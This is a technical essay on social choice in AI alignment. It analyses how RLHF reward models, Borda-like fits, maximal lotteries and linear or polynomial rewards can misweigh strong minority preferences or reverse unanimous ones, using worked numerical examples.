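| η | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Maximal lottery | Bradley–Terry reward |
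|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The last column is a range because Borda's exact worst case is unknown. Unusually, none of these figures depends on the number of answers. If people always chose the answer they prefer, Borda and every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner would have infinite distortion.

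### Why the bounds hold

The proof replaces the curve with straight lines. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼. Over the whole range from no preference to the strongest possible one, its average slope is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, which is smaller. Write W(y) for the average utility of y. Bounding the curve with these two slopes and averaging over people gives

P(y over z) − ½ ≤ η × ( ¼ W(y) − ℓ W(z) )

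If y wins at least half the votes, the left side is not negative, so W(z) is at most W(y)/(4ℓ), which is κW(y). An answer that wins or ties a contest therefore has at least 1/κ of its rival's average utility.

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest welfare, so its welfare is at most a factor of κ below the highest. A Borda winner only has to win half its contests against opponents drawn from the comparison distribution, and it may lose to the best answer directly. Its welfare can be a factor of κ below the average opponent's, which can itself be another factor of κ below the best answer's.

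An example with η = 4.6 and a long list of answers shows why no method can beat κ. In it, 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The majority's preference is tiny, but it falls on the steep part of the curve, so it produces just enough votes to cancel the minority's, and every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0229 and the others have 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34, but the data don't reveal which answer is special. Any method has to guess, and with so many answers it will almost always miss the special one.

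### Staying close to the old model

Real training limits how far the policy may drift, which changes how the methods compare. A KL limit can rule out the highest-reward answer, and then the order of the remaining answers matters. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η under such a limit.

A small version of the construction has three answers, X, Y and Z. For 96% of people, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0. For the other 4%, Y is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The average utilities are 0.96 for Z, 0.19 for X and 0.04 for Y. If Z makes up 98% of the comparison pool, X and Y make up 1% each, and η is 4.6, then X and Y are compared almost entirely with Z. X wins 4.4% of its comparisons with Z, and Y wins 4.9%. Y wins more often because the minority's strong preference for it raises its chance of beating Z from 50% to 99% within that group,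 while the majority's mild liking for X raises X's chance only from 1% to 2.5% within theirs. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y above X, although X would beat Y by 69% to 31% in direct comparisons.

This does no harm if the model can learn to give Z. But suppose the old model gave X and Y equally often, and Z so rarely that the KL limit keeps it rare. Training moves probability from X to Y, and the model produces about a fifth of the welfare it could have produced.

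Nash learning avoids this problem. The same KL limit applies to its opponent, so the learned policy must at least tie with the best permitted policy, and the one-step proof still holds. Its distortion stays at κ for any old model and any limit. If developers use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that drifts no further from the old model than the learned policy does.

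RLHF can do even worse when the answers in a pair are not drawn independently, because its distortion then has no upper limit, whatever η is. Gölz and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Under some ways of choosing pairs, the top model on such a leaderboard could be far less useful on average than one below it.

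#### A defence of RLHF

The exponential loss occurs only when the comparison pool differs greatly from the old model's answers. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, so the second is more a refinement of the first than a disagreement with it.

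They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They measure the mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison pool and its probability under the old model. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to η × B, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times η, the same order as the best possible. In the example above, if the old model gave Z once in 10,000 answers, the ratio for Z would be 9,800 and its logarithm about 9.2. If the comparisons had come from the old model, most would have been between X and Y, and X would have received the highest reward.

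The exponential result still stands, but Oko and colleagues show that developers can avoid its cause. Developers come close to meeting the condition if they collect comparisons between their current model's own answers, but may not if they reuse a data set of other models' answers. The public summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that some loss is unavoidable under a mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. "Optimal up to a constant" also leaves room for a real difference, since without a KL limit, the original lower bound on RLHF's distortion is about twice the distortion of maximal lotteries when η is large.

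### From the worst case to the ordinary case

A ratio can be large even when little is at stake. In the example that proves the lower bound, choosing the wrong answer loses 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same straight-line reasoning can also limit the absolute loss. With η at 4.6, an answer that ties with a rival can fall short of it by at most about 0.20 in average utility. The loss reaches that limit when 41% of people prefer the rival by 1 and 59% prefer the tied answer by about 0.37. The ratio there is only 1.9, so the population with the worst ratio is not the one with the largest loss.

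Ratios also depend on where zero is set. Suppose that in the strong-minority case each annotator's less preferred answer is worth 0. A then averages 0.36 and B averages 0.06, a ratio of 6. If every answer were worth 0.1 more to everybody, the ratio would fall to 2.9, although B's average would still be 0.3 below A's.

Worst-case rankings of methods can be misleading for the same reasons. When people never make mistakes, plurality has the lowest distortion of any rule that picks a single answer without randomising. Gölz and colleagues note that voting theorists widely disregard plurality, and they count such recommendations as a weakness of the classical approach. Their noisy model gives more believable results, but they depend on η. The 1% used to get the value of 4.6 is an assumption about annotators rather than a measurement.

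Still, the pattern behind the bounds, in which a few people have a lot at stake and a large majority has a mild preference, is not unusual. It also describes the chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant. The bounds show how vulnerable each method is to this pattern, but predicting the loss on real prompts would require data in which the same people vote on answers and credibly report how much each answer is worth to them.

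### Asking how much

The direct remedy is to collect strengths along with votes. Suppose the five annotators can mark a preference as slight or strong. One way to use the marks is a margin loss, which subtracts a required lead m from the reward gap:

loss = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m )

The stronger the mark, the larger m is and the further ahead the chosen answer has to be. Another way is to treat the mark as a number s and fit the gap to it directly:

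loss = ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − s )²

Annotators could also declare a tie whenever their preference is as weak as 0.1, with each tie counting as half a win for each answer. The table shows the fitted lead for the pair A and B. The margin is 3 for a strong preference and 0 for a slight one, and the squared loss uses the true strengths.

| Data and loss | Strong minority | Strong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Plain votes, Bradley–Terry | B by 0.41 | B by 0.41 |
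| Votes with ties, Bradley–Terry | A by 0.85 | B by 1.39 |
| Margin loss | A by 0.48 | B by 2.52 |
| Squared loss on the strengths | A by 0.30 | B by 0.50 |

All three remedies find the better answer, but only the squared loss recovers the average difference in utility. The margin loss limits how much a strong preference can count. If the majority's preference is slight and has a margin of 0, a minority of less than a third can never prevail, however large its margin. Under average utility, a minority with a preference strength of 0.9 would prevail over a majority with a strength of 0.1 if it made up more than a tenth of the group.

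With the squared loss, a single score per answer can also reproduce all the average differences in utility, because each person's differences sum to zero around any loop of answers, and so do their averages. The scores don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as the comparisons link all the answers and the people who judge each pair are a fair sample of the population. Majority cycles and the dependence on the mix of opponents come from turning strengths into votes, so they disappear if developers can measure strength accurately.

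That condition is hard to meet. On a scale with three levels in each direction, a person who barely prefers an answer must mark 1, and a person who passionately prefers it can mark only 3. A minority with strong preferences must then make up more than 25% of the annotators, rather than 10%, to outweigh a majority with slight preferences. Processing can also discard the strengths that annotators record. In the strong-minority case, NVIDIA's merging rule for HelpSteer3 would keep the three slight votes for B and drop both strong votes for A as outliers.

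#### Rating answers one at a time

Annotators can instead judge each answer separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines such judgements with ordinary comparisons. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. An optional training step uses labels of good, normal or bad to push each answer's probability into the matching part of the scale. Two excellent answers can then both get high ratings, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward only places them relative to each other.

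The method as a whole improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The quality labels account for little of this. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks, and over three of them after removing one with known contamination, for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model:

| Model size | Four benchmarks, without and with labels | Three benchmarks, without and with labels |
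|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.4, 70.3 | 64.6, 64.9 |
| 14 billion | 72.6, 72.3 | 67.0, 67.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.2, 73.9 | 68.5, 68.9 |
| 72 billion | 73.1, 73.8 | 67.6, 68.6 |

These scores mostly measure whether a model ranks the better answer above a worse one, so getting the size of the gap right would hardly raise them. A test of preference strength would need prompts like the strong-minority case, where the majority chooses one answer but another has the higher average.

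The paper also presents its distributions as a way to capture disagreement between annotators, but they capture only part of it because the formula treats the two answers' ratings as independent. Suppose half the people rate A at 9 and B at 8, and the other half rate A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A, but independent draws from the two distributions put A ahead only 75% of the time.

#### Timing the choice

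People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close, so an annotator's response time may indicate strength of preference without an extra question. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and colleagues for this idea, one of them on alignment with heterogeneous preferences.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, shows how decision time could reveal the strength of a preference. An annotator gathers noisy impressions that, on average, slightly favour the answer they like better, and stops when the running total reaches either of two thresholds. The chance of choosing an answer is then exactly logistic in the strength of the preference, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The average time is proportional to tanh(v)/v, where v is half of η times the difference in utility and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.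 With η at 4.6, an annotator takes a little under half as long when the difference in utility is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

If this model is right and everyone has the same known threshold, the developer can recover the average strength of preference from one timed vote per person, which isn't possible with untimed votes. The developer counts votes for A as positive and votes for B as negative, and gives quick votes more weight than slow ones. For very quick votes, the right weight is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken.

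These assumptions hold less well for chatbot answers. Much of the response time is spent reading, which depends on the length of the answers and the annotator's reading speed. Cautious annotators have a higher decision threshold, so all their preferences look weak, while annotators who click without reading appear to have strong ones. Developers would at least need to subtract reading time and compare the time taken for each vote with the same annotator's usual time.

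### Whether strengths are comparable between people

All of this assumes that 0.9 for one person means the same as 0.9 for another. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons have any factual content, because a person's choices show how they rank options and trade them off, but not how their satisfaction compares with someone else's.

The objection also applies to the noisy-choice model, because a person's choices depend only on the difference in utility multiplied by η, which sets how consistently they choose. An annotator who cares half as much but chooses twice as consistently produces the same votes. By giving everyone the same η, Gölz and colleagues in effect treat consistency as a measure of how much people care. An expert who reliably spots a small flaw would count as having a stronger preference than a distracted user who needs the answer badly.

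Developers could rescale each person's utilities so that their favourite answer is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. This gives everyone an equal say, but the scale again depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose annotators 3, 4 and 5, who rank the answers B, A, C, find A nearly as good as B, so that A is worth 0.9 to them after rescaling. For annotators 1 and 2, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. A then averages 0.94 and B averages 0.60. If developers remove C, which nobody ranks first, A becomes the worst answer for the three who prefer B, and its utility for them drops to 0. B then wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

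Fixed reference points would help more. A scale that runs from "useless to me" to "solved my problem" doesn't change when C is removed. People may still read the words differently, though, and anyone who learns that strong marks carry more weight has a reason to exaggerate. A rough comparison between people's scales can also be enough. In the strong-minority case, A has the higher total as long as one unit on the minority's scale is worth more than a sixth of a unit on the majority's.

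Another option is Nash welfare, which needs no common unit because it multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but if we take one person from each half, the product of their utilities is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the first. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten would multiply both products by ten and leave the order unchanged. The method still requires a zero point for each person, and an answer with zero utility for one person scores zero however much everyone else likes it.

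## When one function must score every answer

Most of the calculations so far let each answer's score vary independently, so raising A's reward did not change the rewards of B and C. A real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters. Sharing parameters limits which collective rankings the model can express, and can make it contradict a preference that every annotator holds.

### One set of weights

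The simplest case to analyse is a linear reward. Each answer y has a fixed list of d numbers, its feature vector x(y), and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · x(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

The function scores every answer with the same weights θ, and training can change only these weights. A reward model built on a language model has this form if developers freeze the network and train only the layer that outputs the score.

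When a training step raises the reward of y relative to z, it adds a multiple of x(y) − x(z) to θ. The reward of any other answer w then changes by the same multiple of (x(y) − x(z)) · x(w). If w resembles y more than it resembles z, its reward therefore tends to rise, even if nobody compared w with anything.

A linear reward with few features can't produce most rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other, so four of the six possible rankings can't occur. A single feature also couldn't represent both groups in the running example, because the ranking A, C, B requires C's value to lie between those of A and B, while B, A, C requires A's value to lie between those of B and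 C.

A linear reward with two features can produce more rankings. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only where two answers tie, and each pair ties in two opposite directions. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so varying the weights can produce at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

### A unanimous preference reversed

When each answer can have its own score and all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit always respects unanimity, because it ranks answers by Borda score and an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear rewards lose this guarantee. For the Bradley–Terry loss and each of a broad class of other convex losses, there are annotators and answers for which the linear reward that minimizes the loss ranks one answer below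 another that every annotator likes less. This can happen even if everyone ranks every answer and each person's ranking fits some linear reward exactly.

Adding a fourth answer, D, turns the running example into such a case. Suppose the features are:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Annotators 1 and 2 have the weights (−1, 0), which rank the answers A, C, D, B. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 have the weights (1, 3), which rank them B, D, A, C. Without D, these are the rankings from the running example, and all five annotators still prefer A to C. If every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry fits are:

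| | B | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Linear reward | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.001 | 0 |

Free scores put A level with B at the top. The linear reward, with weights of about 0.187 and 0.129, puts A last.

This happens because A and C have nearly the same features. A comparison affects each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature, and on both features B and C differ 200 times as much as A and C do. To rank A above C, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. That would reduce the loss on A and C only slightly and increase the loss on the other pairs by more.

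Making both weights larger does not help, because people split 3–2 on those other pairs and the loss penalises a large gap in either direction. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget for the weights, with longer differences having more influence over it.

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses a similar layout. It starts with three answers at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which a majority ranks in that order and a minority in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry rewards are then equally spaced, and this forces the second weight to be exactly zero. Next, the proof adds a copy of each answer, shifted slightly to the left. The copy of the answer at (0, 0) also moves up a little, and everyone prefers it to the original. But a reward that depends only on the first feature ranks that copy lower. If the shifts are small enough,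 the best weights for all six answers stay close to the original ones, so the reversal remains. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that a corrected one makes it work.)

The reversal has little effect on A and C themselves. Their rewards differ by 0.0012, so if the old model gave them equally often and β is 50, the new model gives A about 6% less often than C. But the error grows with distance. An unseen answer at (−1, 0.5) lies in the same direction from C as A does, but 100 times as far away, and all five annotators would prefer it to C. Its reward would be −0.12, and a model that initially gave the two equally often would end up giving C about 450 times as often as the unseen answer.

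If the annotators had compared such an answer with the others, its larger difference from C would have had more influence on the weights. In the example, the fit ranks A above C if A is moved to five times its original distance from C. The risk is therefore in directions that the comparisons barely cover.

### Enforcing unanimity

Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the majority's order whenever some linear reward can express it. When none can, the fitted reward must reverse at least one majority preference, and the majority graph doesn't show which preferences are unanimous. The same paper proves that no rule based only on this graph can guarantee that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference.

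Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, adds the missing information:

1. List every pair on which all annotators agree.
2. Take the answers in order of Copeland score (the number of rivals each beats by majority), and put the first one that can come top in first place. An answer can come top if some linear reward ranks it there and respects every pair on the list.
3. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled.

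Each check is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers. In the example, the Copeland order is B, D, A, C. The weights (1, 3) produce this order, so the rule returns it and A stays above C.

The rule respects unanimity, and it follows the majority's order if a linear reward can express that order. An answer that more than half of the annotators rank first comes first in the result. If some annotators move the winning answer up in their rankings, it still wins.

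These guarantees depend on the assumption that a linear reward can reproduce every annotator's ranking. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that satisfies all the unanimous preferences. The rule also needs to know which answer the majority prefers in every pair and whether anyone disagreed. Even with many annotators, one careless vote is enough to remove a pair from the list of unanimous preferences.

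Merging data can change the outcome too, since two groups whose data separately lead to the same ranking may lead to a different one when combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule avoids this by choosing, from the rankings a linear function can express, the one that contradicts the fewest votes, but it violates unanimity. Ge and colleagues found that adding unanimity as a constraint brings the merging problem back.

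The rule also determines only the order of the answers, while reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between their scores. The weights (1, 3) and (1, 300) both rank the four answers B, D, A, C. B leads D by 1 with either set, but D leads A by about 4 with (1, 3) and by about 300 with (1, 300). The two sets can also rank unseen answers differently, since an answer at (5, 0) would beat D with (1, 3) but lose to it with (1, 300).

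Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators' rankings are linear. They add a correction ε(y) to each answer's reward, making it θ · x(y) + ε(y), and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction with which the rewards satisfy unanimity and the majorities. If the majorities form cycles, the program drops enough of them to break the cycles. The total measures how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express.

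Answers not seen in training have no correction, so only the linear part can score them. Another version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong on its own. On *Machine Deliberation*, a real data set with labels from individual annotators, its linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. That figure combines reversed majorities with reversed unanimous preferences, so it doesn't show how common the unanimous reversals, the more serious kind, were.

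### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether standard training could avoid these reversals with a more flexible reward function or better data. They treat principles, rather than people, as the voters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a written list of principles guides the comparisons between answers. A handful of principles will agree more often than a crowd of annotators, so unanimity is a more useful requirement. A reward function would violate it, for instance, by giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

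Making the reward function more flexible doesn't by itself remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, there is a counterexample with three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two of the answers nearly coincide, as A and C do. The other answers are placed so that only one polynomial of that degree matches the best free rewards, and it scores the two close answers in the wrong order. The resulting ranking also violates the majority's order.

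They prove a similar failure of unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

These theorems fix the type of function first and then construct a data set large enough to make it fail. If a finite data set is fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give its distinct answers whatever scores the fit requires. With complete comparisons, the polynomial then reproduces the free scores and respects unanimity. The theorems show that no fixed degree or width is safe for every data set. They do not show that large reward models usually fail.

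### Better-spread comparisons

The other approach changes the data. With a linear reward, a comparison between y and z depends only on the difference x(y) − x(z), which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between answers that nobody compared. The only other condition is that at least two voters have different directions.

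For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation shows why. Write q for a difference of length 1. The slope of the loss is zero when

average of q × σ(θ · q) = average of q × (share of voters who prefer direction q)

where both averages run over all directions. By symmetry, the left side points along θ. On the right, a voter with weights v contributes the average of q over the half of all directions where v · q is positive. This points along v and has the same length for every voter. The fitted θ therefore points along the average of the voters' weight vectors, after scaling each to length 1. If v · q is positive for every voter, it is positive for the average too, so unanimity holds.

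An average can go against the majority. For the five annotators, it is about (−0.21, 0.57), which ranks the answers D, B, A, C. A is back above C, but D is now above B, although three of the five prefer B. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail in this setting for a wide class of losses. They also question whether it is desirable here. With two groups of voters, a majority rule would have to switch entirely from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the smaller group became the larger one, while an average moves gradually.

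Real comparisons aren't evenly spread, but developers can at least scale each difference to length 1 before computing the loss. Doing this to the six comparisons in the example gives rewards of 1.15 for D, 0.55 for B, 0.015 for A and 0 for C. This again restores the unanimous preference and reverses the majority's choice between B and D.

Equal lengths guarantee unanimity in general only if the directions are also evenly covered. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample showing that even coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary. They suggest balancing the directions by giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones, but leave open how to choose these comparisons and how many a developer would need. As with the weights against near-duplicates, someone also has to choose the feature space in which coverage should be even.

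These results are weaker than the claim in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, mentioned earlier, that suitable weights secure both unanimity and majorities. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* also says that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees", but the revised paper proves this only for unanimity, and only with linear rewards and the condition on lengths.

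### What the features hide

Features also determine which answers a reward model can tell apart. If two answers have the same features, they must get the same reward, so the rewards can't reflect any disagreement about them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates the loss this causes from the loss that remains because one score per answer can't reproduce people's choices.

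Write P for the true win rate of y over z. Write P̃ for the average win rate over all pairs that have the same features as y and z. The excess loss is the average loss of the reward model minus the loss of a predictor that knows every win rate. It splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL( P ‖ P̃ ) + average of KL( P̃ ‖ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) )

Here the KL divergence measures how badly one win rate predicts another. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the features don't capture, and the second, the agreement cost, comes from patterns that the features capture but the rewards don't match. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only their average win rate affects how well it fits.

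The paper's example is the earlier three-way majority cycle, with two-thirds of the votes for the winner of each contest. Suppose A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, it must give A and C the same reward. B beats one of them and loses to the other by the same margin, so every averaged win rate is 50%. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair of different answers. With both features, the model can give all three answers different rewards, but no scores can follow the cycle and the best rewards are still equal. The embedding loss is now zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

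In the running example with three answers, an extra feature does more. The table compares features that can't distinguish A from C with features that separate all three answers, using the best Bradley–Terry fit and the average loss over the three pairs:

| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C look alike | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | B |
| All three differ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | A |

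The loss of agreement here is about twice that in the cycle, although the five annotators' majorities form no cycle. The features also change the winner, so choosing them is part of choosing how to combine people's preferences. When the features don't distinguish A from C, the function can't reflect A's unanimous win over C, and B comes first by 60% to 40%.

#### Can more features hurt?

The paper argues that a reward model can have too many features as well as too few, because richer features reveal more cycles. Its experiments use joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). The researchers turned each text into features with pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each group of items that looked alike. As the number of dimensions rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement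 cost increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, but the paper gives no best value and argues that it depends on the data set.

It makes sense that the two terms move in opposite directions, but the rise in the total needs another explanation. The paper assumes that finer features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, so any reward that was available before is still available, and the lowest possible total can't go up. That minimum stays the same in the cycle and falls by half in the running example. The rise may come from an incomplete fit. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may stop further from the optimum when there are more scores to fit.

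For DPO, the rewards implied by a fixed policy were averaged within each group, without refitting at each dimension. Finer groups can therefore expose errors in the policy that averaging over coarser groups had hidden. Overfitting would be a good reason to prefer fewer features, but the losses on the real data were computed on the full data sets, so they don't measure how well the scores predict new choices.

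The paper also examines repeatedly refitting the reward and shifting the model towards highly rewarded answers. It proves that this process can settle only when all the answers the model still gives have the same reward, and treats that outcome as degenerate. But a model that always gives one excellent answer also meets this condition. Ordinary RLHF penalises moving away from the old model, which lets training settle while rewards still differ, but this update has no such penalty. In a synthetic test, total excess loss rose over ten rounds, so repeated refitting doesn't necessarily correct the problem by itself.

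### From fixed features to trained ones

The theorems about linear rewards assume fixed features, and the experiments on jokes, sushi and dialogues used pretrained encoders. Developers of reward models usually train the whole network, so a comparison between A and C changes the layers that produce the features as well as the final weights, and it can move the two answers' features apart. A large enough network could reach the free scores for every answer in its training data. Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that their counterexamples extend to transformers, and real training usually stops before reaching the minimum that the theorems describe.

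However, training the features doesn't determine how the model will score new answers. The conditions for a reversal could also plausibly arise in practice. In the earlier medical example, where the two answers give doses of 5 and 50 milligrams, every informed annotator would prefer the safe dose. But if most of the other comparisons concern length or tone, on which people disagree, they may largely determine how the model scores the small difference between the doses. A developer would then have good reason to collect more comparisons like the one between the doses.

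A developer could test for the problem by collecting pairs on which a large panel agrees unanimously, training the model on some and holding back the rest. If the model reversed only held-back pairs, it might have had too little data. If a well-trained model still reversed pairs it had trained on, and these were mostly pairs with similar features, the cause would more likely be the one in the theorems.
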